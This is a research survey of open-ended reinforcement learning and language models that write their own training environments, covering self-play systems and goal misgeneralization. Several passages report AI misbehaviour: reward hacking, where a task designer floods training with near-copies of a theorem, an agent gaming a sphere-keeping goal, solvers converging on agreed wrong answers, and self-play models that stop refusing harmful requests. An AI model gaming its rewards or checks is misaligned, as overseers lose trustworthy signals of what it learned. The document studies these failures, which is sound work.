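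Stooke and colleagues trained five generations this way, and each new generation learned partly by imitating the best agent of the previous one. In the first two generations, agents earned reward for achieving their goal and then for undoing it, which encouraged them to explore. The final agent had trained on about 700,000 games.

The agent then played 11,746 held-out tasks and earned some reward on 95% of them. The researchers found that the remaining tasks were impossible even for people. The agent could earn some reward by satisfying the goal for a single time step. On a stricter measure, which compares its score with that of the best mix of trained agents on the same goal, its median was 112% and its tenth percentile was 82%. In a separate experiment, removing the task filter cut the tenth-percentile score by about 65%.

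The agent could also play games written by hand, including capture the flag. In one test, it had to reach a pyramid on an upper floor with no ramp, a situation that could not occur in training. It threw objects around until a slab landed against the ledge, froze the slab in place with a gadget and walked up it. Stooke and colleagues say the throwing could have been a search for a hidden ramp, or just a habit of moving things around when nothing else worked.

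XLand agents received their goal as an input at every step, but they did not see their reward, so they had to judge from their surroundings whether they had achieved the goal. The CoinRun agents were not told their goal. In XLand the goal also changed from game to game, so an agent that ignored it would have lost reward. The results are good evidence that agents can learn to follow new goals when told what they are, but little evidence of what an agent would do without a stated goal, or if the stated goal and the reward conflicted.

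An agent can meet a stated goal in an unintended way. In one game, the agent had to keep a sphere off the bottom floor without holding it. The fourth-generation agent repeatedly picked the sphere up and dropped it, earning reward while the sphere was in the air. The fifth-generation agent often trapped the sphere against a wall on a slope.

### Judging what is interesting

A larger space of tasks also contains more trivial ones. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that keeps learning to arrange silverware in slightly different ways. Every arrangement is new and learnable, but the agent gains little from it. Formulas for novelty tend to fail when an algorithm optimises them, because the algorithm can score well by producing many superficially different results. Enhanced POET's ranking measure would discount an arrangement that ranks agents in the same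 order as an earlier one, but the measure requires running every agent on every candidate.

OMNI uses a language model to make this judgement. OMNI first measures learning progress by comparing a fast and a slow running average of the agent's success rate on each task. A large difference means the agent is improving at the task or forgetting it, so OMNI gives the task a high weight. The language model then receives a list of what the agent can already do and predicts which other tasks people would find interesting. OMNI multiplies the weights of the boring ones by 0.001. If collecting three pieces of wood has a weight of 0.2 and making a pickaxe has a weight of 0.1, the agent practises collecting wood twice as often. Once the model marks collecting wood as boring, making a pickaxe gets about 99.8% of the practice between the two.

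OMNI uses a language model to judge which tasks are interesting. Zhang and colleagues tested it in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, with 15 interesting tasks, 90 boring ones that mostly repeated the same tasks with different numbers, and 1,023 extremely difficult ones. In Crafter and two other environments, OMNI did better than choosing tasks at random or by learning progress alone. However, Zhang and colleagues had decided in advance which Crafter tasks were boring. The test shows that a language model can recognise obvious repetition, which is easier than recognising the value of an unfamiliar task.

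*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) extended the method so that language models also create the tasks. The system keeps an archive of tasks that agents have solved or failed. It picks one at random, retrieves similar ones, and has a language model propose a new task in ordinary language, such as crossing a bridge with moving segments. A language model then writes Python code for the world, how it changes at each step, the reward and the conditions for ending an attempt. If the code fails to compile, the model gets the error message and up to five chances to fix it. The system then compares the finished task with similar ones in the archive and discards it if it isn't interesting. Otherwise, an agent trains on the task, and an automatic success detector checks whether the agent has solved it.

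Because Python can express any computation, a system that writes environments in Python could in principle generate any environment that a computer can simulate. Faldor and colleagues limited theirs to one physics simulator and mainly used a simple robot with six actions, training a separate specialist agent for each task. Writing the reward as code also creates a new source of error, because the code can run without crashing and still reward the wrong thing.

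OMNI-EPIC's language models don't learn from how useful their environments turn out to be. *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) combines environments written as code with regret-based training. It rewards the model that writes the environments when they are solvable but still difficult for the agent.

### What counts as open-ended

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes et al., 2024) defines a system as open-ended for an observer if the things it produces are both novel and learnable. They are novel if they keep surprising an observer who knows the earlier ones, and learnable if they become easier to predict as the observer sees more of the history. A generator that repeats one maze is not open-ended because it produces nothing novel, and neither is a stream of random digits, which is not learnable because seeing more digits doesn't help to predict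 the next.

Whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. An average Go player watching the program AlphaZero improve would eventually stop learning from its play, while an expert could follow it for longer. Once the observer is fixed, though, researchers can measure open-endedness. A self-improving agent could be its own observer, so it might remain open-ended by its own standard after people could no longer understand what it produced.

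In 2019 Jeff Clune, one of POET's creators, proposed a much more ambitious system, an "AI-generating algorithm" that would learn to produce general intelligence instead of relying on researchers to design it piece by piece. It would search for network architectures, learning algorithms and training environments together. OMNI-EPIC is meant as a step towards generating the environments. Clune calls the ability to generate any possible learning environment Darwin Completeness, but Faldor and colleagues warn that so large a space may be impossible to search effectively.

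### Creativity and control

In 2020 Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman argued that open-ended search poses a safety problem because people may not be able to control its creativity predictably. Tighter constraints make the results easier to predict, but they can rule out the unexpected discoveries that the search depends on. Wang and colleagues had presented the same unpredictability as a strength of Enhanced POET, which they hoped would produce remarkable results that no one knew in advance.

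The POET experiments give some support to a trade-off between control and creativity. The gradual curriculum, which controlled the whole route to a target, failed on the harder courses, and the original POET stalled when its short list of obstacles ran out. But neither restriction was a safety measure. Forbidding a small class of dangerous environments might reduce creativity much less than planning the entire route, but these experiments did not test that.

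Later work treats the problem as one to manage during development. Faldor and colleagues write that general-purpose agents will be beneficial only if developers address the risks, including those specific to open-ended systems. Sheth and colleagues, in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025), call for human and automated oversight, continuous safety evaluations, and guidelines that evolve with the system while preserving its creativity. Updating the guidelines makes sense because rules written for the first environments may not fit later ones. But if the system produces environments that its overseers cannot understand, they will find it hard to tell whether the updated guidelines still work.

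## Language models that write training environments

OMNI-EPIC used language models to write environments for a simulated robot. An agent that handles bookings or repairs software needs a different kind of environment, such as a shop with stock and orders, or a code repository with failing tests. Language models can now write these too, including the data, the tools and the grader.

Li and colleagues divide the methods into two families. In symbolic synthesis, a model writes explicit rules, usually as code, that run the environment. In neural synthesis, a trained network acts as the environment and predicts the result of each action as an image, text or an internal representation. Some symbolic methods build on existing tasks, some build on real-world material, and "de novo" methods start almost from scratch.

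An environment written in code keeps track of changes more reliably than one simulated by a language model. If an agent cancels an order in a coded shop, the order stays cancelled, whereas a language model simulating the shop may later describe the order as active. The simulation also requires another call to the model at every step.

### One pipeline from start to finish

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, describe Agent World Model, a pipeline that produced 1,000 environments imitating websites and apps. The language model GPT-5 did the writing, and people supplied little beyond the names of 100 popular websites. The pipeline has five steps:

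1. GPT-5 proposes scenarios, such as an online shop or a veterinary clinic's office system. A classifier keeps those that revolve around creating, reading, changing and deleting records. It rejects news sites and encyclopedias, because a model can't convincingly fake their content. Another filter removes near-duplicates.
2. For each scenario, GPT-5 writes ten tasks before any software exists, and these tasks serve as the specification. The agent must be able to do each one without clicking through pages, and it starts out logged in.
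3. GPT-5 designs a database that supports the tasks and fills it with sample records. A task to cancel an order, for example, needs an orders table with a status column, and an order to cancel.
4. GPT-5 specifies a set of tools, such as one that looks up a product, and then writes the Python code behind them. Each tool call reads or changes the database. The environments average 35 tools and about 2,000 lines of code, and in pilot tests GPT-5 often produced inconsistent tools when it skipped the specification.
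5. For each task, GPT-5 writes a function that compares the database before and after the agent's attempt. In the shop, this function could check whether the right order now has the status "cancelled".

The pipeline runs each piece of code or data as soon as GPT-5 has written it. If something fails, a model summarises the error and GPT-5 tries again with the summary added to its instructions, up to five times. More than 85% of the pieces ran on the first attempt. To save money, Wang and colleagues accepted databases in which up to 10% of the tables or sample records had failed. The model calls cost about $57 per 100 samples, or well under a dollar per environment.

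This kind of repair catches crashes but not mistakes in logic. Two other language models inspected 100 of the environments and found at least one bug in 74% and 83% of them, respectively. They classified 14% and 11.5% of the tasks as impossible because of bugs. Many of the bugs were missing checks for unusual inputs, which an agent may never encounter, and only about 4% of training attempts hit an error in the environment.

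Because the environment may be at fault, GPT-5 classifies each attempt using both the output of the database comparison and a record of the agent's actions. A completed task earns a reward of 1, a partly completed task earns 0.1, and a failure earns 0, whether the agent or the environment caused it. A badly formed tool call ends the attempt immediately with a reward of −1.

Code that checks the database and a language model's judgement can each correct errors in the other. In one case, an agent created a duplicate event by mistake and added a session to the duplicate. Its tool calls had all succeeded, but the database showed that the real event had not changed. In another, the agent had succeeded but the database looked the same before and after, so the code alone would have marked the attempt as a failure. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with both kinds of evidence scored 65.9 on a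 tool-use benchmark, compared with 60.0 with only code and 55.5 with only the language model's judgement. Errors in generated graders are common, and a later section covers them.

### What the training changed

Wang and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models, with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, on 3,315 tasks from 526 of the environments. They used group relative policy optimization with 16 attempts per task. At each training step, 1,024 copies of the environments ran in parallel, each with its own database.

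They then tested the models on three benchmarks not used to build the environments. BFCLv3 tests whether a model calls the right functions, τ²-bench simulates customer-service conversations, and MCP-Universe uses real online tools. One comparison model trained on the same tasks, with GPT-5 simulating the environment. Another came from EnvScaler, a system with 191 coded environments built from existing task sets. The table gives the scores for the 8-billion-parameter models.

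| Training | BFCLv3 | τ²-bench | MCP-Universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 53.8 | 26.4 | 6.7 |
| Environments simulated by GPT-5 | 52.5 | 31.3 | 6.2 |
| EnvScaler | 36.8 | 39.4 | 5.6 |
| Agent World Model | 65.9 | 33.5 | 11.2 |

Agent World Model was the only method that improved on the original model in all three tests. EnvScaler did better on τ²-bench. Wang and colleagues suggest this may be because its source tasks overlap with that benchmark.

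Most of the improvement on BFCLv3 came from easy questions. The 8-billion-parameter model gained 26.7 points on questions that need few tool calls and only 1.1 points on those that need the most. It also got worse at recognising when no tool would help, and its score in that category fell from 76.4 to 70.8. Wang and colleagues attribute this to their format rule, which rewards tool use and penalises refusals. If they are right, the model learned to call tools unnecessarily because of the scoring in its training environments. However, the other two models' scores in this category hardly changed.

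A separate evaluation raises doubts about the BFCLv3 result. While evaluating their own system in *Agent-World*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) retested the 8-billion-parameter model. It scored 40.0% on a later version of the benchmark, compared with 40.4% for the original model. It still did better than the original on τ²-bench, with 34.4% against 26.2%.

The difference may come from the test format. Wang and colleagues required models to reach every tool through two general commands, one to list the tools and one to call them, and they had trained their own model with the same commands. In a category that appears in both versions of the benchmark, the original model scored 59.6% in their test and 90.2% in the later one. Some of the reported gain may therefore come from familiarity with the two commands.

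### Other sources, difficulty controls and checks

Agent World Model cannot adjust difficulty to the agent. Between 24% and 28% of its training tasks, depending on the model, went unsolved throughout training. Three other systems handle difficulty differently, start from different material and use different criteria for accepting tasks. *AutoForge* (Cai, Fang et al., 2025) starts from the documentation of existing tools. Agent-World (Dong et al.), which is unrelated to Agent World Model, starts from listings of real tools and mines the web for data. *Envs-FORGE* (Wu, Yang et al., 2026) rewrites existing tasks for command-line agents.

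| System | Starting material | Difficulty | Check on each task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent World Model | 100 website names | No adjustment | Code and data run, with some errors allowed |
| AutoForge | Tool documentation | Longer and more complex chains of tool calls | Planned tool calls run and give a final state |
| Agent-World | Tool listings, industry documents and web data | Longer chains, then tasks aimed at the agent's failures | A test agent succeeds in at least two of five attempts |
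| Envs-FORGE | Existing command-line tasks | Rewrites aimed at a 50% pass rate | The reference solution passes the generated tests |

AutoForge plans a task's solution before writing the task. A language model draws a graph of the tools, with an arrow wherever one tool's output could serve as another's input, and a random walk along the arrows gives a sequence of calls. The model then merges two sequences, removes duplicated steps and inserts steps that need reasoning, such as adding up the prices that an earlier call returned. Finally, it writes a request that this sequence would satisfy. The pipeline executes the planned calls and saves the resulting database state, and an agent earns a reward of 1 only if it ends in the same state, regardless of the order of its calls.

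Cai and colleagues generated 10 environments, with 1,078 tasks. Their 30-billion-parameter model rose from 26.3% to 76.3% on the telecommunications part of τ²-bench and from 58.8% to 74.8% on the retail part. It also improved on a Chinese-language benchmark whose tools it had never seen. When Wang and colleagues limited their 4-billion-parameter model to 10 environments, its performance deteriorated severely. The experiments differ too much to compare directly, since Cai and colleagues used a larger model and first trained it on examples of successful attempts. Still, Cai and colleagues' results show that a few environments can be enough under some conditions.

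Agent-World builds its environments from real data. A research agent searches the web for material on each theme, builds a database from it, and expands the database over several rounds. A coding agent writes tools for the database and tests for each tool, and the pipeline keeps the tools that run and pass more than half of their tests. This produced 1,978 environments with 19,822 tools. When Dong and colleagues increased the number of training environments from none to the full set, the average score on four test domains rose from 18.4% to 38.5%, with most of the gain coming from the first 500 environments.

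Like AutoForge, Agent-World builds some of its tasks by random walks between tools. It makes these tasks harder by lengthening the walk, by choosing tools with less obvious connections, and by rewriting the request so that it doesn't hint at which tools to use. For other tasks, a language model writes a complete Python solution with loops and conditions, which a simple chain of calls can't express.

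Dong and colleagues then test the trained agent on new tasks in environments sampled from 20 categories. A diagnostic model reads the records of the agent's failures, identifies the environments where it is weak, and writes guidelines for new tasks there. The agent then trains on those tasks. Over two rounds, a 14-billion-parameter model's score on a database benchmark rose from 29.5% to 36.3% and then 38.1%. Dong and colleagues did not compare it with a model trained equally long on untargeted tasks, so some of the gain may come from the additional training. The models that write the tasks do not learn from the results, unlike the task designers in the next section.

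Envs-FORGE adjusts difficulty task by task. It measures the agent's pass rate p on an existing task and considers six ways to rewrite it. A rewrite can make the task harder, make it easier or vary it at about the same difficulty, and each of these can stay with the same skills or move to neighbouring ones. The method assumes that making a task harder with the same skills lowers the pass rate by 0.25, and that doing so with neighbouring skills lowers it by about 0.16. Easier rewrites raise it by the same amounts. If p′ is the predicted pass rate, the score of a rewrite is

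F = exp(−(p′ − 0.5)² / 0.08)

which is highest when the agent should succeed half the time. For a task with a pass rate of 0.8, a harder version with the same skills has a predicted rate of 0.55 and a score of 0.97. A harder version with neighbouring skills scores 0.79, a variation of equal difficulty 0.32, and an easier version with the same skills 0.04. A language model then carries out the best rewrite, changing the instructions, files, reference solution, tests and software container together. The assumed shifts in pass rate are fixed guesses, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, and an actual rewrite may turn out harder or easier than predicted.

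Wu and colleagues compared Envs-FORGE with three fixed recipes for rewriting tasks, using 100 checked environments from each method. Without extra training, a 35-billion-parameter model solved 40.0% of the tasks in one command-line benchmark. Training on environments from the best fixed recipe raised this to 46.8%, and training on those from Envs-FORGE raised it to 49.2%. Most of the improvement therefore came from having 100 working environments, and choosing their difficulty added another 2.4 points.

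The acceptance checks rule out different faults. Running a reference solution, as Envs-FORGE does, shows that the tests accept at least one answer, but not that they reject wrong ones. Having an agent attempt the task, as Agent-World does, is better evidence that another model can solve it, but it discards sound tasks that are too hard for that agent.

### Cost and the share that works

*AutoEnv* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline that turns a theme into a written description and then a formal specification. Coding agents use the specification to write a small text-based game and a generator for its levels. The environments cost an average of $4.12 each, and 90% of them ran successfully.

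Two further checks reduced that share. The level generator had to reliably produce valid levels, for example with reachable goals. Zhang and colleagues also had a stronger and a weaker language model play each game, and discarded games in which the weaker one consistently scored higher, since their rewards were probably close to random. Of the first 100 themes, 65 produced an environment that passed every check. If each of the 100 cost $4.12, each usable environment cost about $6.30.

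Zhang and colleagues kept 36 of these games as a benchmark. In eight of them, words have misleading meanings, so that poison restores health and water reduces it. An agent can do well in these eight only by noticing what its actions do. This suggests one way to generate environments that penalise agents for relying on the usual meanings of words.

These costs are far below the commercial prices that Barber and Denain's interviewees gave, but the products are not equivalent. A buyer of a commercial environment presumably expects a grader that someone has checked, and none of the costs above include having a person read through each generated environment.

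### What developers disclose

The Chinese company DeepSeek has described using generated environments for a released model, DeepSeek-V3.2. According to Wang and colleagues, the company's pipeline created thousands of executable environments for general-purpose agents. DeepSeek released neither the pipeline nor the environments, so outsiders can't inspect the graders or count the errors as they can for Agent World Model.

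Other companies have published research without saying how much of it goes into their products. AutoForge comes from Tongyi Lab at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, and used one Qwen model to write environments for another. An earlier pipeline from the same lab generated environments for supervised training on examples. Agent-World is joint work by Renmin University of China and ByteDance's Seed team, which develops the Doubao models. A Doubao model supplied 40,000 example attempts for it, but the agents trained in the environments were Qwen models. These papers show that the laboratories can generate environments on a large scale. It is reasonable to infer that they use the same methods for their main models, but the experiments don't establish this.

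Google DeepMind has described a related method for SIMA 2, an agent that acts in three-dimensional virtual worlds. The company's language model, Gemini, sets tasks and rewards for the agent, including in worlds that another model generates. Anthropic said in August 2026 that it had paused some of its higher-risk training environments, but the pause does not show whether people or models wrote them.

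The share of closed models' training environments that were written by a machine does not appear to be public. Developers have a strong reason to generate environments because doing so is cheap, but the prices that Barber and Denain report show that developers were also buying them from outside suppliers. A closed model's behaviour is therefore weak evidence about machine-written environments in particular, since the model may have learned that behaviour in environments that people built.

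## Models that set tasks for themselves

In most of the pipelines above, the model that writes environments never learns from the agent's results. Self-play on tasks trains that model as well as the agent. A designer writes tasks, a solver attempts them, and the solver's results determine the designer's reward. Some systems use a single network for both roles, with a different prompt for each, while others train two copies of the same model.

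### Absolute Zero and R-Zero

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained one language model as both task designer and solver, without any outside tasks. Each task consists of a short Python program, an input and an output, with one of the three hidden from the solver. The designer writes a program and an input, and a Python interpreter runs the program on that input to get the output. The solver must predict the output, find an input that produces it, or reconstruct the program. Python also checks the answer, so the method needs no human labels or learned judge.

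If p is the share of attempts that succeed, the designer's reward for a valid task is

r = 1 − p if 0 < p < 1, and 0 otherwise

A task that the solver gets right in one of eight attempts receives a reward of 0.875, and one that it gets right in seven receives 0.125. The formula therefore gives the highest rewards to tasks the solver nearly always fails, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. Learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the solver's success rate, would score the two tasks equally. Two 7-billion-parameter models trained with Zhao and colleagues' reward gained 10.9 and 15.2 points on average in mathematics, although they had practised only on code.

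R-Zero, another system from 2025, trains a designer and a solver that start from the same base model, and rewards the designer for questions on which the solver is uncertain. It checks answers by consensus among the solver's attempts, according to *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026). This check doesn't need an interpreter, but it gives full reward to any wrong answer that most attempts share.

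Zhao and colleagues also reported that a version of their system built on Llama 3.1 8B occasionally produced disturbing chains of thought. They called this an "uh-oh moment" and cited it as a reason to work on safety-aware training. These chains of thought are weak evidence about the model's goals, because they don't show that the model acts on them. Only a comparison with the same model before self-play could show whether the training was responsible.

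### SPADE

In SPADE, which Liu and colleagues released in August 2026, a single model writes whole environments and then trains in them. Each environment is a Python program whose main functions are "reset", which starts an episode, and "step", which carries out one action and returns the result. In a word-guessing game, for example, "reset" picks a secret word, and "step" marks the letters of each guess and gives a reward of 1 for the right word. Because "step" also assigns the reward, the model writes its own grader.

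The designer also attaches a hint of a few sentences to each environment. The hint gives the key idea and the format of the answer, but the designer's instructions forbid it from revealing the answer itself. The solver plays the environment 16 times with the hint and 16 times without it, and the difference estimates regret:

Hint-based regret = average return with the hint − average return without it

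Like PAIRED, SPADE gives low scores to mastered and impossible environments, but it gives the same agent extra information, in the form of a hint, instead of using a second agent. With the hint, the average return rose from 0 to 1 in one generated environment and from 0.30 to 0.65 in another.

A bad hint can lower the solver's return and make the estimate negative. This happened for long stretches with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, although both still improved. SPADE counts negative values as zero and combines regret with a target for difficulty:

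Designer's reward = 0.4 · R + 0.6 · D

R is the regret, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. D is highest when the solver wins between 40% and 60% of its attempts without the hint, and it falls steadily outside that band. Suppose that a win scores 1, that regret needs no rescaling, and that D runs from 1 inside the band to 0 at a win rate of zero. If the solver always wins an environment with the hint and never wins it without, the designer's reward is 0.4. If the solver instead wins half the time without the hint, the reward is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. The combined reward is therefore higher for environments that the solver wins about half the time without the hint, even when others have higher regret.

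Two inputs keep the designer from repeating itself. Each round, it receives newly sampled documents from an outside corpus (15,000 mathematics and science texts in the games experiments). It also receives earlier environments with high regret and can write variations on them. The system discards programs that don't run. The solver trains on 24 games at a time, and the designer replaces the set every four training steps. Training in either role updates the same weights.

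Liu and colleagues tested SPADE on eight benchmarks of mathematics, science, coding and puzzles. The table gives the average scores for a 30-billion-parameter model. For each SPADE variant and the GPT-5.5 set, it reports the checkpoint that scored best on these same benchmarks, which may inflate the scores.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 50.2 |
| RLVE's hand-built environments | 53.0 |
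| Fixed set written by GPT-5.5 | 53.0 |
| SPADE | 58.3 |
| SPADE without the memory of earlier environments | 53.2 |
| SPADE without the corpus | 53.5 |
| SPADE without designer training or memory | 40.5 |

More than four-fifths of SPADE's total gain came from the four puzzle categories. The model's score on competition mathematics rose by only about one point. In a separate experiment with generated tool-use environments, the model's score on one benchmark of multi-step tasks rose from 62.0 to 75.9.

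The variant that scored 40.5 was almost 10 points below the original model, so training on self-written environments can make a model worse. This variant lacked both designer training and the memory, so its score doesn't show how much each contributed. Another variant based the designer's reward on how far the solver's success departed from its recent average. It scored 55.9, so part of SPADE's gain depends on the particular reward.

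Without the corpus, the designer often repeated itself. Liu and colleagues measured diversity as the effective number of distinct environments divided by the number sampled, which was 0.68 with the corpus and 0.04 without it. Late in training, the version without the corpus produced the same rotating-maze task 41 times in a row. The variant that scored 40.5 had the corpus and a diversity of 0.70, so variety alone is not enough. Even with the full method, the solver won between 20% and 80% of the time on only about a third of the environments late in training.

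Training also reduced the share of the designer's physics environments that stated the governing formula at the start, from 25% to 5%. Liu and colleagues interpret this as the environments becoming harder. But a designer could also produce this change by moving useful information from the task into the hint, which would increase hint-based regret. The difficulty band limits this tactic, because the solver still has to win about half the time without the hint.

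### Why self-play collapses

Besides becoming repetitive, self-play can fail when the solver keeps earning reward while its answers get worse. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) studied this failure in *Survive or Collapse* by separating the reward from the admission check, the test a generated task must pass before it enters training.

A 4-billion-parameter model was trained to predict what Python programs print. The admission check ran each program twice and accepted it only if it finished without error and gave the same output both times. The solver was rewarded either for matching the executed output or for agreement, the share of its 16 attempts that gave the same answer. The designer earned more when the solver's answers did not match the reference, which was either the executed output or the output the designer claimed.

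Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a small arithmetic language with 15 operators, where every accepted expression has exactly one integer result. The table gives the accuracy after training. Before training, accuracy was about 0.14 on the Python task and 0.53 on the arithmetic task.

| Admission check | Designer's reward based on | Solver's reward based on | Python | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
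| On | Executed output | Executed output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Executed output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Executed output | Executed output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Claimed output | Executed output | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Executed output | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

The model learned with the check on, even when the solver's reward did not depend on the correct answer, but accuracy on the Python task fell below 0.01 under every reward when the check was off.

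Agreement rewards fail without the check because the solver can maximise them by giving the same answer every time. Once all 16 attempts match, each earns full reward and the advantages are zero, so training no longer pushes the solver towards the correct answer. Within about 200 steps, the solver was earning almost full reward while giving almost no correct answers.

A solver rewarded for matching the executed output fails for a different reason. A Python program that prints a set of words may print them in a different order on each run, so the solver can't predict the output. Without the check, such programs filled the training pool. The arithmetic language cannot produce ambiguous programs, so it needs no check for them, and there the solvers rewarded for correct outputs stayed near their starting accuracy. Pu and colleagues' conclusion that no reward is enough without a check therefore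 applies to environments like Python, where a task can be ambiguous.

The designer can speed up the collapse by writing better tasks. When Pu and colleagues rewarded the solver for agreement and used no admission check, the Python run collapsed faster if the designer's reward used the executed output. They call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. Their explanation is that such a designer concentrates on clean programs with clear answers, on which the solver's attempts can easily agree. The solver's reward doesn't require the agreed answer to be correct, so clean tasks let it reach a false consensus sooner. The effect may depend on the task, since in the arithmetic language the run whose designer used executed outputs finished with higher accuracy than the other (0.38 against 0.18).

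The damage from an imperfect check can go unnoticed at first. Pu and colleagues let a fixed share of the programs that failed the check into training, using the agreement reward and the designer's claimed outputs. At 5%, the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on held-out output-prediction tasks barely changed. That held-out accuracy was still 0.651 at 20%, but only 0.004 at 40%. Even at 40%, a broader average over several kinds of coding task stayed slightly above its starting value, so a developer who watched only that average would have missed the drop.

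Under the strict check, fewer than 1% of the designer's proposals entered the pool late in training, and learning stalled. Letting in more faulty programs made the results worse. Pu and colleagues suggest adding tasks from outside instead, much as SPADE does with its corpus.

Tasks without an executable answer need another kind of check. In *Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025), the designer receives a known answer, searches the web and writes a difficult question that should lead to it. The designer earns reward when the solver fails, so it could earn reward by writing questions that don't fit the answer. To prevent this, the system gives the solver the documents the designer found, mixed with some unrelated ones, and admits the question only if the solver then answers it correctly. In the actual task, the solver has to find the evidence itself. The result of the check depends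 partly on the solver's reading ability and on a language model that judges the answers.

### Changing what the designer is paid for

Even a valid task of the right difficulty may teach the wrong skill. *CompassPlay* (2026) keeps Absolute Zero's coding tasks but pays the designer for tasks likely to improve performance on a chosen set of reference problems. For a task with a verified solution, it computes the gradient, which gives the direction of change in the network's weights that affects the solver's error most. It then compares this with the gradient for the reference problems:

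r = cos(g_task, g_reference)

The cosine is 1 if both gradients point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. A high value predicts that a small training step on the task would also reduce the error on the reference problems. This reward applies only to tasks that the solver gets right in some but not all attempts.

With 32 mathematics problems as the reference set, the average coding score was 58.4, compared with 56.9 under Absolute Zero's difficulty reward, and the mathematics score was 50.4, compared with 47.7. The gradients increased the compute for each run from 71 to 95 GPU-hours. When each method had 69 GPU-hours, the advantage was only about 1 point in coding and 0.7 in mathematics. A single run that trained only the solver scored 48.0 in mathematics, so rewarding the designer for difficulty did not clearly help there.

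The same reward failed when the designer was given its target. In experiments with formal proofs, the designer received a theorem the solver had already proved, and its proof supplied the reference gradient. By iteration 75, 96% of the eligible tasks were near-copies of the theorem, often with only the names changed. A copy has almost the same gradient as the original, so it earned a high reward without giving the solver anything new to learn. This reward hacking occurred even though a proof checker had verified every proof. The researchers then multiplied the reward by 1 − J, where J measures the overlap in wording, and copying fell below 0.5%. The revised method solved as many theorems in 93 iterations as the difficulty reward had in 150.

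Another problem is that a designer may not know what is possible in an environment it has not explored. Explorer-Zero therefore has its designer act first in the environment, which may be a simulated house or a set of connected apps. The designer announces a task and carries it out, saving the environment's state at each intermediate step and at the end. The final state becomes the solver's target, so at least one sequence of actions is known to reach it.

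If p is the solver's success rate, the difficulty part of the designer's reward is 1 − |2p − 1|, which is highest when the solver succeeds half the time. The designer also earns bonuses for recording intermediate steps and using different kinds of action. The solver earns 1 if it reaches the final state, and otherwise earns the share of intermediate states it reached. If four attempts at a four-step task all fail but complete 0, 1, 2 and 3 steps, they earn 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, whereas a pass-or-fail grader would score them all 0 and provide no learning signal.

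Liu, Belli and colleagues used this method to train 4-billion-parameter models, whose success rate in a text-based household environment rose from 17% to 85%. The strongest rival self-play method reached 66%. In a set of simulated apps, a 30-billion-parameter model reached 60%, close to the 63% it achieved with human-written training tasks. When the designer generated tasks without exploring, the success rate in the apps was 29%. Exploration raised it to 46%, and the intermediate steps accounted for the rest of the gain. Adding those steps changed both the tasks and the solver's reward, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

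### What the model is rewarded for

In Absolute Zero, SPADE and CompassPlay's coding experiments, the designer and solver share weights, so training rewards the same network for solving tasks and for inventing tasks that it often fails. R-Zero and Explorer-Zero train the two roles separately, so the final solver has not also been rewarded for making tasks difficult. The shared network might learn to design hard tasks only when its prompt asks for them, or some of this behaviour might carry over to other work. None of these experiments tests which happens. A future experiment could give both kinds of solver the same ordinary assignments and check whether the one with shared weights makes them needlessly difficult.

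A model can gain skills that serve many different goals, so better benchmark scores don't answer the question either. Liu and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions, SPADE's solver at equilibrium plays every valid environment optimally without hints. But "optimally" refers to the reward function the designer wrote, which may be wrong. Liu, Belli and colleagues similarly note that Explorer-Zero's checks measure whether the agent completed a task, not whether the task was safe or appropriate.

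In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested Absolute Zero models built on Qwen2.5 on benchmarks of harmful requests before and after self-play, and found that all the models became less safe. In two further runs of 200 steps, they repeated one of the tests every 10 steps and found that safety declined gradually. A separate computer-use agent that generated its own curriculum stopped refusing some harmful instructions and stopped avoiding phishing sites. Shao and colleagues describe this agent's change as forgetting. These tests measure refusals and risky actions, not goals, and a model can forget to refuse without acquiring a harmful aim.

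## The case that adversarial environments teach the intended goal

A proxy goal survives training only if the agent loses little reward by pursuing it. According to the first of the three views, an adversary that searches for the agent's failures will find the levels where pursuing the proxy loses reward, and the agent will train on them until it pursues the intended goal. The early evidence for this view came from CoinRun, and in 2025 researchers added two theorems and grid-world experiments.

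### The kind of variety that matters

CoinRun's levels already vary in terrain and obstacles, but Langosco and colleagues kept the coin at the right-hand end, and their agents learned to run right. The researchers identify two conditions that goal misgeneralization requires. Training has to vary enough for the agent's skills to work in new levels, and some proxy has to track the reward in training but diverge from it later. Varying the terrain satisfies the first condition, but running right still leads to the coin in every training level.

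How often an agent gets the coin is poor evidence of whether it is pursuing the coin, because an agent that runs right will often hit it by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, an agent trained with the coin always at the right-hand end got the coin in 59.13% of levels with randomly placed coins. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the small difference may reflect only the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues allowed for accidental hits by working out how often an agent would touch a coin it could not see. Even the agents trained only with the coin at the end missed a moved coin less often than an agent that could not see it would, so the coin had some influence on them.

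Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem, and doing it more often helped further. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that training levels need not cover every position, since agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level generalized to coins placed anywhere. Agents needed more variation in mazes. When Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the upper right corner, agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

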